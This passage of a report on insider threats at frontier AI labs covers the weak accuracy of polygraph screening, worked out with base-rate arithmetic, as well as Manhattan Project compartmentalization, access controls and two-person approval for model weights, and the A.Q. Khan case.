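Even a thorough background check can miss a spy like Theodore Hall. The polygraph, or lie detector, appeals to security officials because it seems to show what employees are hiding even when their records look clean. After 1999 the US government made thousands of people at its nuclear weapons labs subject to polygraph tests, then narrowed the program in 2006 after scientists reviewed the evidence and raised objections. The mathematics behind those objections applies to any test that looks for a few spies among thousands of innocent people.

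### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. That inference is weak because no bodily response is unique to lying. An honest person's heart may race for fear that the examiner won't believe him, just as a liar's may for fear of getting caught.

Most tests use comparison questions. The examiner checks whether someone reacts more strongly to questions about the suspected offense than to questions about ordinary past lapses, which make most people a little uneasy. A concealed information test instead checks whether someone reacts to a detail that only the culprit would know, so investigators can use it only when they have such a detail.

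A question about a known event, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", usually has a clear answer. Screening has no such event, so the examiner has to ask something broader, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may not know the truthful answer. The National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions. AI researchers, who discuss work with friends at rival companies, would have at least as much trouble deciding whether they had ever shared something confidential.

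Screening job applicants adds another difficulty because the examiner has to predict future spying from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use. The committee found no plausible theory connecting the two.

### Screening at the weapons labs

In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the Energy Department, which owns the weapons labs, to consider polygraph screening among other protections. The program grew quickly after the Wen Ho Lee affair. Cumming (2003), in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a report for Congress, says the department began developing its first screening program in March 1999 for about 800 employees. Congress extended testing to 13,000 employees that October and to about 20,000 the next year.

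Many scientists objected. Al Zelicoff of Sandia National Laboratories led critics who complained that the tests were unscientific and flagged innocent workers while missing spies. In 2002 a commission on security at the labs, headed by John Hamre, reported "severe morale problems" and recommended using the polygraph mainly for investigations.

In November 2000, the department itself had asked the National Academies to review the science. Congress then ordered a new polygraph program that would take the review into account.

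### The evidence on accuracy

The committee found 57 studies good enough to use. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 3,099 tests in all, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers, some of whom had committed a mock crime. The other seven used 582 tests from real investigations.

The National Research Council compared polygraph studies using an accuracy index, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91, with a median of 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. The index is not the percentage of people classified correctly. For example, a test with an index of 0.80, set to be equally accurate for liars and truthful people, correctly classifies 72.5 percent of each group.

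Most of the studies fell short of the quality that American science agencies normally require for funding, and their results varied widely. When researchers set the test to fail about 10 percent of truthful people, it caught from 43 to 100 percent of the liars.

The committee thought that even the average results overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice. Laboratory volunteers had a clear, recent act to lie about. In the field studies, examiners often knew the other evidence, and researchers could include only cases where a confession or other strong evidence had established the truth. A guilty suspect who fails the test and then confesses counts as a correct result, but one who passes and never confesses may not appear in the data.

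Hardly any of this research concerned screening. A Pentagon study of the Energy Department's own method, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, reported an index of 0.90. But examiners further questioned truthful volunteers who failed and dropped some from the study after finding an innocent explanation, which made false positives look rarer than they were. The only study of real-life screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It produced an index of 0.81, but the test questions covered matters such as traffic convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana, and the study did not meet the committee's quality standard.

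The committee concluded that polygraph tests about known events distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly, among people untrained in evading them. It did not think the evidence justified extending that conclusion to screening, where accuracy is almost certainly lower.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone should expect, and calculated the results for two cut-offs. The "suspicious" cut-off fails people on fairly weak signs of deception, while the "friendly" one fails them only on much stronger signs.

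| Cut-off | Result | Spies | Innocent employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Suspicious | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Friendly | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Friendly | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Either | All tested | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The suspicious cut-off catches most of the spies, but they are hidden among 1,598 innocent people who also failed. The friendly cut-off produces a manageable number of suspects, but eight of the ten spies keep their access.

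Bayes' rule, which combines a test result with how common the condition was beforehand, explains why. It needs three numbers:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of employees who are spies. Here it is 10 in 10,000, or 0.001.
- *s* is the sensitivity, the share of spies who fail the test. At the suspicious cut-off it is 0.8.
- *f* is the false positive rate, the share of innocent people who fail. At the suspicious cut-off it is 1,598 out of 9,990, or about 0.16.

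The chance that someone who fails is a spy is the number of spies who fail divided by everyone who fails:

*P*(spy | fail) = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598) ≈ 0.005

A spy is five times as likely as an innocent person to fail, so a failed test is evidence of spying. But innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to one, so a failure raises the odds of spying only to about one to 200. At the friendly cut-off, 20 percent of spies (*s* = 0.2) and about 0.4 percent of innocent people (*f* ≈ 0.004) fail, so about 5 percent of those who fail are spies.

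Passing means even less, because someone who passes with the friendly cut-off still has a 0.08 percent chance of being a spy, down from 0.1 percent before the test. Yet the National Research Council found that many officials believed passing clears a person of suspicion.

Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen also spied for Moscow, and the committee estimated that three tests over 15 years would probably not have caught him before he did considerable damage. The committee also assumed in its calculations that nobody tries to beat the test. But laboratory evidence suggests that some people can deliberately alter their responses, and trained spies have the most reason to try.

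### A lab with 5,000 employees

A frontier lab with 5,000 employees and 5 spies has the same base rate, so the percentages do not change. At the suspicious cut-off, 4 spies and about 799 innocent employees fail, while 1 spy and 4,196 innocent employees pass. At the friendly cut-off, 1 spy and about 20 innocent employees fail, and 4 spies pass.

At twenty hours each, investigating the 803 people who failed would take about 16,000 hours, or more than eight investigators working full time for a year. Meanwhile, the lab would have to decide whether those people, a sixth of its staff, should keep their access.

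Five spies would be a lot for a lab of that size, but not an absurd number. Los Alamos had at least four during the war, with a technical staff of around 3,000. If the lab had only one spy, someone who failed would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being the spy. If it had none, about 800 people would still fail, so the number of failures would not show whether the lab had any spies.

The number of innocent people who fail for every guilty person caught depends more on the base rate than on the test's cut-off or accuracy. The next table shows this number at different base rates, using figures from the National Research Council. The examples in the first column were added for this report to show what each base rate might look like at a lab.

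| Who takes the test | Suspicious cut-off, index 0.90 | Suspicious cut-off, index 0.80 | Friendly cut-off, index 0.90 | Friendly cut-off, index 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, with one spy per 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 20 | 104 |
| 100 people with access to a stolen file, one of them the thief | 21 | 45 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 people who entered a room, one of whom planted a recorder | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
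| Two suspects, one of them guilty | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Improving the index from 0.80 to 0.90 roughly halves the false alarms per spy at the suspicious cut-off. Testing ten people connected with a known event, instead of the whole staff, cuts them about a hundredfold. A test about a known event is also likely to be more accurate because its questions are clearer. So ordinary investigative work, such as finding out who entered the room, does far more to make a polygraph informative than a better machine would.

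Testing only the staff with the most sensitive access helps less than it appears to. If one of 50 such employees is a spy, a test with an index of 0.90 at the suspicious cut-off would still fail about eight innocent people. A commission headed by former FBI director William Webster recommended limiting tests to the highest-risk personnel and claimed that this minimized the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false positives but leaves each innocent person tested just as likely to fail. At an AI lab, those eight people might be very hard to replace.

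### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening can accept all of this and still argue that the tests are useful. A potential spy who expects a test may decide not to steal, or not to apply for the job. Others may admit misconduct during the interview because they think the machine will expose them. Neither effect requires the polygraph to be accurate, as long as people believe it is.

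The National Research Council thought both effects were likely but was struck by how little research existed on deterrence. It expected random tests to deter people better than tests on a fixed schedule. On admissions, it cited a 2001 Pentagon report in which 290 of 8,784 people (3 percent) had "significant responses and/or provided substantive information". That total combines reactions on the charts with admissions and doesn't show whether any concerned espionage.

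According to a 2025 commentary in Defense One, some applicants admitted minor security infractions, undeclared relationships or drug use from decades earlier after an examiner mentioned an anomaly on the chart. Undeclared relationships could matter to a counterintelligence officer, but the other admissions have little to do with spying.

Admissions can also mislead the examiner. In several screening studies, examiners could often tell that someone was lying but could not reliably identify which answer was the lie. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get a confession to something trivial and stop before discovering the serious matter.

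The tests can also do serious harm. According to the Webster commission, the CIA at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results. Some were effectively suspended for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

The case for deterrence is even weaker at an AI lab. Deterrence relies on employees overestimating the polygraph, but many AI researchers work with false positive rates every day and would quickly notice if hundreds of their colleagues failed.

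### How the Energy Department narrowed its program

At first the department wanted to keep the existing screening program, and proposed doing so in April 2003, citing the war in Iraq and the fight against terrorism. Most public comments were critical, and managers at the weapons labs worried about morale and recruitment. A revised proposal in 2005 kept mandatory screening for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. Of the ten people and groups who commented on that version, only one supported relying on the polygraph.

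The Department of Energy (2006) said in its final rule that Congress had left it no authority to abandon polygraphs entirely. It also argued that the National Academies had objected only to using results as the sole basis for decisions about access. This was a generous reading, because the Academies' committee had accepted positive results as a trigger for further investigation "if polygraph screening is to be used at all", and had recommended relying less on employee screening in general.

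The new rule still changed a great deal. Employees in sensitive positions now start with a counterintelligence review of their files, repeated every five years. The department uses a polygraph in five situations:

- The review finds signs of secret or unreported foreign ties that call for a test.
- The employee will work on another agency's activities inside the department, and that agency requires a test.
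- The employee will move to another agency temporarily or permanently, and that agency requests one.
- The department selects the employee at random.
- A specific incident suggests a foreign intelligence connection.

The department can't deny someone access or take action against an employee solely because of a test result. But an employee who refuses a test about a specific incident normally loses access to the protected information and has their clearance reviewed.

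The rule allows random screening tests, which require no specific cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a later edition of Cumming's report, therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the rule as ending screening tests without specific cause. The random pool includes system administrators with access to classified systems. Their closest equivalents at an AI lab are the people who can override controls on model weights.

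These provisions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations on August 12, 2026, but the Pentagon has moved toward more testing. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported a plan for random polygraphs of people at its headquarters, including many top officials. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that investigators were looking for the source of leaks to journalists. Investigators in such a case at least know that leaks occurred, but if only one of those 50 people was responsible, most of those who failed the test would probably still be innocent.

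### What the 1988 law allows

Most private labs could not copy even the narrower program. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analyzers and similar devices, to screen applicants or staff. Before 1988, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered consequences such as losing a job after wrongly failing a polygraph, according to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002).

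The Act does not apply to government employers. It also lets the federal government test some people who work for private companies:

- employees of Defense Department contractors, for counterintelligence purposes
- employees of Energy Department contractors, in connection with its atomic energy defense work
- contractors of the intelligence agencies and the FBI
- contractor employees whose duties involve top secret information or special access programs, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work

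A frontier lab could come under several of these exemptions. The Defense Department provision, in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024), covers "any employee of any contractor", so, read literally, it could apply to staff who do no government work. But the lab could not give the tests itself. Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the national defense exemptions allow only the federal government to give tests, not private employers or contractors.

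A private employer's only realistic option of its own is to request a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. It may ask an employee to take the test if he had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects he was involved. It must explain its reasons in writing, and it needs additional evidence before punishing him for failing or refusing. Labs in California must also follow a state law that forbids making the test a condition of employment.

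These restrictions fit the scientific evidence fairly well. Congress still lets private employers use the polygraph for the purpose with the most scientific support, but only after other evidence has reduced the number of suspects.

### Software that scores staff for suspicion

Newer tools that score employees from their voices, faces, messages or computer activity could also flag far more innocent people than spies. The Intercept (2023) reported one company's claim that its lie detector, which combines eye tracking with traditional measurements, is 90 percent accurate. If that means it correctly classifies 90 percent of spies and 90 percent of innocent people, then in a lab with 5 spies among 5,000 employees, it would flag four or five spies and about 500 innocent people. About 99 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

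AI screening tools face the same problem. Critics quoted in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) argue that using AI to judge trustworthiness from speech, vocal stress or facial expressions lacks scientific backing and will compound errors. Even a much better tool would struggle because spies are so rare. To catch four of the five spies and have half the people it flagged be spies, it could flag only four of the 4,995 innocent employees, a false positive rate of 0.08 percent.

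Software that monitors staff continuously has many more chances to be wrong. If it scores all 5,000 people every working day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about five false alarms a day, or roughly 1,250 a year. Many would involve the same people, such as those who work unusual hours or travel often.

Combining different kinds of evidence can help. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the suspicious polygraph, but its errors are independent. Of the 803 people who failed the polygraph, only about three spies and 128 innocent employees would also fail the second check. However, nearly two of the five spies would now escape, on average. A second polygraph would probably not be independent enough, because someone who was nervous the first time is likely to be nervous again. Comparing a score with records of which files the person copied would be more informative.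 The National Research Council thought such combinations should work in principle, but it found no serious studies of them for security screening.

The Energy Department's rule against acting on a polygraph result alone applies well to these tools, but its original program of testing thousands of people does not. A high score can justify discreetly reviewing records the lab already holds, but not taking away someone's access or treating them as a suspect. A low score is no reason to relax the controls on model weights. Before buying a tool, a lab should multiply the vendor's false positive rate by the number of people it will score and by how often it will score them, then check whether it has enough investigators to handle that many false alarms.

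## Limiting what each employee can see

Compartmentalization means dividing information so that each person sees only what their own work requires. It limits the damage from spies that a lab fails to catch through vetting or any later testing of staff. General Groves applied it throughout the Manhattan Project, but J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax it at Los Alamos, where both Fuchs and Hall were spying by the end of 1944.

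### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's exception

Groves let workers know only what they needed to know and discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and only he knew about the entire project. In his memoirs, Groves claimed that these restrictions also made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

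Limiting what each employee can see works when managers can split a job into tasks in advance and someone more senior can combine the results. An operator at an Oak Ridge separation plant could watch a dial and turn a knob without knowing that the machine was enriching uranium. Bomb design was much harder to divide. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, explains that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to work together on problems that nobody could foresee until the work was well under way. Many of the recruits had already done other military research and were convinced that compartmentalization had obstructed it.

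Groves at first wanted to put the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer got free discussion inside the laboratory by accepting tighter controls on contact with the outside world, so the fences, censored mail and travel restrictions existed partly to make that openness possible. An AI lab that copies the open discussion but lets everybody go home in the evening lacks the isolation that Oppenheimer accepted in exchange.

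Groves also made Oppenheimer responsible for the laboratory's security policy, which meant Army officers would not decide what scientists could tell each other. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules in force by June 1943. Anyone could have a written document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular information, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. The library kept a list of who could read what. Nobody regulated conversation, though Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke.

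The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical work. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Hawkins and colleagues conceded that the colloquium was the hardest channel of communication to justify on technical grounds and appeared to be the greatest security hazard, since anyone who attended regularly would learn how the whole laboratory was progressing. Speakers reduced the risk a little by leaving out some numbers, as well as details that mattered more to an enemy than to a scientist.

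### What openness gave the scientists and the spies

Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, was one of the people who made free discussion at Los Alamos useful. Most of the scientists there were nuclear physicists with little experience of how materials flow under explosive pressure. Taylor explained that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this principle mattered for interpreting explosives experiments, designing the bomb's trigger, designing the implosion bomb itself and predicting the nuclear explosion. If the groups doing this work had been strictly separated, someone would have had to guess in advance which of them needed to hear from him.

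Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the same British mission as Taylor. The Americans placed its members in existing groups across nearly all of the laboratory's divisions, and the colloquium let a scientist like Fuchs follow work far outside his own. But he needed to know the implosion design to do his own job, so stricter rules would have narrowed his reports without protecting the main secret.

The other spies also learned much of what they knew through their own work. Greenglass, a machinist, was not among those Groves and Oppenheimer admitted to the colloquium, but he could still sketch the parts his shop made. Koval spied at Oak Ridge, where Groves's compartments were much tighter, but he monitored radiation safety, and people who check safety usually have a reason to enter many areas.

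Openness probably also helped the Soviets corroborate what their spies reported. Fuchs and Hall could more easily describe the same bomb independently because the laboratory let both of them see much of it, and a second account was valuable to officials who feared disinformation.

### What secrecy cost

The best evidence on how compartments hindered work concerns communication between sites. In June 1943 Groves's organization allowed named representatives of Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory to exchange certain chemical, metallurgical and nuclear data. They could not discuss how the plutonium reactors worked, how the weapons were designed or when production amounts of material would be ready.

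Hawkins and colleagues reported two consequences of restricting information. A review committee found that Los Alamos had learned about uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, somewhat by accident. Estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive were also so vague and contradictory that the laboratory's governing board called scheduling impossible and said unnecessary delays were certain. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November.

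David Hawkins wrote this part of the history in 1946, using the laboratory's records, so it is good evidence that the scientists complained at the time. But he had been one of the laboratory's administrators, so he gave its side of the argument. He did not estimate how much time the scientists lost to the restrictions.

The best-known stories about the drawbacks of such limits come from the physicist Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at the time and told them about thirty years later. The first story in *Los Alamos From Below* begins with staff at Oak Ridge repeatedly mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on going to see what they were doing, although the Army wanted to keep the laboratory's information in one place. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water and discovered that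 they planned to handle purified uranium the same way.

The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold a dangerous amount. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount a bomb needs. The solution would not explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill the people nearby.

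Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics to them. The colonel agreed. The Oak Ridge engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign their plants.

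In Feynman's second story, young Army technicians ran punched-card machines that did calculations for the bomb. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for. The technicians became excited, worked at night and invented better methods. The group solved nine problems in the next three months.

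That is nine times as fast, but the explanation was not the only cause. Feynman had just replaced a manager who, by Feynman's account, had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors. The technicians came up with some of these improvements themselves, and might not have done so without knowing the purpose of their work. Still, one story about one group cannot show how much of the gain came from telling them.

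Other sources support the outline of both stories better than the details. The National Park Service reports that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety and worked on punched-card computing, but it doesn't describe the overlooked hazard or give figures for the speed-up. The Department of Energy says Groves banned discussion of Oak Ridge engineering details at Los Alamos, which makes the first story plausible. Wartime memos from the plant would be much better evidence than an entertaining talk given decades later.

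Even if Feynman embellished the Oak Ridge story, it illustrates a risk of compartmentalization that AI labs should take seriously. The people handling a hazard may be in a different compartment from the people able to recognize it. For example, a team that tests a model for dangerous abilities may need to know what the training team changed.

### How AI labs restrict access

OpenAI's engineers could learn about one another's projects through the company's code, much as scientists do at a colloquium. In November 2026 Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, reported that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo). It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Five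 people familiar with the company's practices described these concerns and said some employees had begun raising security worries before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work, fix a common component once for everybody and learn how the whole system fits together. But they can also read about a secret project without anyone deciding that they should.

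OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the change. The two accounts are compatible, because the employees were describing years of practice and the company mostly described its current arrangements. Outsiders can't tell how many useful algorithmic secrets an ordinary engineer can still read.

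Some labs also divide their buildings. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. OpenAI also has separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, with different entry rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park, California, that its other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

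Restricting who can enter a room protects conversations and whiteboards, which file permissions don't cover. After the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If the allegations are true, the most relevant control would have been a locked door. However, a locked door doesn't stop a spy who is on the team allowed inside.

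Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. In May 2025, it announced stronger protections for a new model, including two-person authorization for access to the weights. The RAND security levels that Google DeepMind recommends imply limits on who can read the weights, but an outsider can't learn from them how many employees can read a training method.

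Published policies are a weak guide to what companies do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria for managing risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover much more than access to information, but the reviewers found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

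### AI agents that read the whole repository

The size and disorder of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred thieves, because a person had to know where to look. But Reuters pointed out that AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks, can now search that much material.

Suppose a lab has 10 million lines of code, and an expert can read 1,000 lines an hour. Reading it all would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. At ten tokens a line, the code would be 100 million tokens, which an AI model could process for about $500 at Sella Nevo's 2024 price for running a stolen model. An agent would rarely need to read everything, because it can search for a technique by name, follow references between files and summarize what it finds.

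Agents also make it easier to assemble a secret from pieces that look harmless. A colloquium speaker at Los Alamos could leave out a number and be fairly confident that most of the audience would not go looking for it. At an AI lab, a number left out of a talk is probably in a settings file, an experiment log or an old chat message. An agent can search all three and connect what it finds.

If Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up executives' Saudi meetings, as prosecutors allege, he did not have to know which documents contained that information.

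A lab can't keep agents away from its code, because its engineers use them to write it, but it can limit each agent to what the person instructing it is allowed to see. This is hard when one search tool serves the whole company. Such a tool often reads everything through an account with broad access, then has to filter each answer correctly for the person asking. It will also make everything an employee can open easy to find, including files left open by old permissions that somebody forgot to remove. Before connecting the tool, the lab should check what an ordinary new employee can already open.

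### Why weights are easier to restrict than ideas

Few people at a lab need to read the weights file. Most can send questions to the model, test it or build products around it while the file stays on a protected server. Similarly, a theorist at Los Alamos needed data about plutonium but didn't need access to the metal.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. The most demanding protections, RAND's SL5, would therefore apply only to small groups, and the rest of the organization would not have to work in sealed, government-style rooms. This answers the common complaint that serious security would turn a whole AI company into a military base.

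Nevo's argument applies to weights but not to algorithmic secrets. A better training method is useful only if the people who train models know about it, and its inventors may not know which other team could improve it. Taylor's remark about unstable boundaries would have been much less useful if only one group had heard it. Restricting ideas therefore slows research more than restricting weights does. It also gives less protection, because the people who still need the idea can remember it.

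Speakers at the colloquium shared ideas but left out some numbers, which is a precedent for putting the strictest controls on settings, code and records of failed runs. These controls may also lead people to repeat failed experiments they cannot see. The lab can reduce this waste by letting people ask the responsible team whether it has tried something, without giving them access to the team's whole archive.

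Making approved access too slow is also a problem, because engineers who have to wait days for a file will be tempted to keep their own copy. Frederic de Hoffmann, a physicist who helped decide which Los Alamos papers to declassify after the war, grew tired of walking to the library's guarded vault. According to Feynman, he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman opened all nine with the combination 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant *e*.

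It is harder to limit what safety researchers can access, even when it comes to weights. Some study the numbers inside a model to understand how it reaches an answer. Others retrain a copy to see whether dangerous behavior returns, or test a version without its usual safeguards. If the lab takes away their access, it may protect the model but understand it less well. Managers could also use security as an excuse to keep inconvenient findings from the staff most likely to object. The Oak Ridge hazard is a good precedent for this worry because an outsider had to get around the limits on sharing information to find it.

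Koval got his access through a safety job, so a lab should not exempt safety researchers from its controls just because their purpose is good. It can usually give them what their research requires without letting them take the model file away. A researcher can submit an experiment to run on the protected server and receive the measurements, and can do early work on a smaller, less sensitive model.

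This doesn't completely solve the problem, because new kinds of research need new code, and code that can inspect a model's internal workings may also be able to copy its weights. Somebody has to review the code or limit what it can send back. A few safety researchers will probably still need deeper access, and they should be among the lab's most closely vetted staff. Someone other than the manager of the project they are examining should decide whether they get it.

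### Two-person authorization

A lab can require two people to approve any action that could release the weights. The US military made this kind of rule standard for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Crews who launch land-based missiles likewise use keys or switches that one person cannot operate alone.

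The military applied the rule to prevent sabotage and unauthorized launches, so its long use with nuclear weapons is not evidence that it stops people from stealing information. Nothing like it would have prevented Fuchs from remembering a design.

After the Snowden leaks, the National Security Agency (NSA) applied the two-person rule to data and began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions involving sensitive data. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognize that trusted insiders could be a threat. The NSA also monitored staff for unusual behavior and carried out independent audits, so a fall in leaks would not have shown what the two-person rule achieved by itself.

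A two-person rule suits model weights because labs seldom need to move them. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a model to a new data center would state the reason and the destination, and a colleague who does not report to her would check both. The system would carry out the transfer only after both people had approved it, and it would record who they were.

This arrangement still relies on one person if a single administrator can switch the system off. The second person also needs enough time and knowledge to refuse a request. Reviewing 50 requests a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving them without looking. The rule would be unworkable for everyday reading of code and research notes.

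### How much a smaller group helps

A simple calculation shows why the number of people with access matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them tries to steal the weights in a given year, and let *n* be the number of people. The chance that one person does not try is 1 − *p*. If everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

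*P*(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1 percent, a lab where 2,000 people have access has about an 86 percent chance of at least one attempt each year. With 50 people, the chance is about 5 percent.

Nobody knows the true value of *p* at an AI lab. Los Alamos had a little over one known spy per 1,000 technical staff over the whole war, and somewhat fewer per year, but its workforce and enemies were different from an AI lab's, so the table also shows lower and higher values. The row for 750 people matches the middle tier of the imaginary lab in the discussion of vetting.

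| People with access | *p* = 0.01% a year | *p* = 0.1% a year | *p* = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 750 | 7% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | Almost 100% |

If *p* is 0.1 percent, even a group of 50 people has about a 22 percent chance of producing at least one attempt in five years.

Cutting the group also makes two-person authorization much stronger. With 2,000 people and *p* = 0.1 percent, the chance that at least two would try to steal the weights in the same year is about 59 percent. With 50 people, it is about 0.1 percent. The two thieves would also have to find each other, and Fuchs and Hall never knew about each other's spying.

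The formula assumes that *p* stays the same when the group shrinks, which is doubtful. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer get the weights from 2,000 people may concentrate on the remaining 50. If that made each of them forty times as likely to steal, *p* would rise to 4 percent and the chance of an attempt would return to about 87 percent. This is a worst case, since it would not apply to volunteers such as Hall, whom nobody had targeted, and a lab can vet and support 50 people much more carefully than 2,000. Still, the lab should spend some of the effort it saves on protecting the people who keep their access.

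Employees also don't decide independently whether to steal. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law, and a bitter dispute at a company could turn several colleagues against it at once. If the average value of *p* stays the same, this clustering makes both a year with no thief and a year with two thieves more likely. Those two may already trust each other enough to get around a two-person rule together.

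For ideas, *p* should include careless talk as well as deliberate theft. If each person had a 2 percent chance per year of telling a friend at another company something important, even a group of 50 would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. Restricting ideas to a small group is therefore likely to delay a leak rather than prevent one.

The calculation also leaves out outsiders who take over an employee's account, as well as software that can read the weights without anyone present. A lab might truthfully say that only 50 employees have access while hundreds of automated programs have it too. The lab should count those programs and remove the access they do not need, because a hacker who controls one does not have to recruit anybody.

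## Contractors, suppliers and others who are not employees

Many of the people who can reach an AI lab's weights or methods work for somebody else. Of the seven nuclear insiders, the laboratory hired only Hall and Lee directly. The others came through the British mission, the Army or a subcontractor, so a security program covering only employees would have missed most of the known cases. Outsiders were not necessarily more likely to spy, because soldiers and contractors did most of the Manhattan Project's work.

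### A.Q. Khan at FDO

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the URENCO consortium in 1971 to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. UCN, the Dutch partner, passed some of its research to FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. FDO hired Khan as a metallurgist in May 1972. He was chosen by the head of its metallurgy department, a former fellow student who liked him.

URENCO's rules required anyone who was not British, German or Dutch to get approval from a Joint Committee of the three governments before seeing the kind of classified information that FDO routinely held. *Peddling Peril*, Albright's history of nuclear smuggling, describes how FDO avoided asking for this approval. The firm said Khan would do only metallurgical research, and "estimated" that he would see nothing secret enough to require it. His supporters added that he had lived in Europe for eleven years and wanted to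 settle there, but nobody checked whether he had ever applied for citizenship. The BVD, the Dutch security service, found nothing against him. An official at the economics ministry then cleared him only for low-level Dutch information, not for anything from Britain or Germany. A secret Dutch inquiry concluded in 1979 that the ministry would probably have refused a full application.

The limits on Khan's access did not last long. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, with his employers' consent but without the necessary clearance. The plant was easygoing. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop inside the centrifuge building and colleagues who saw nothing unusual in Khan walking through with a notebook.

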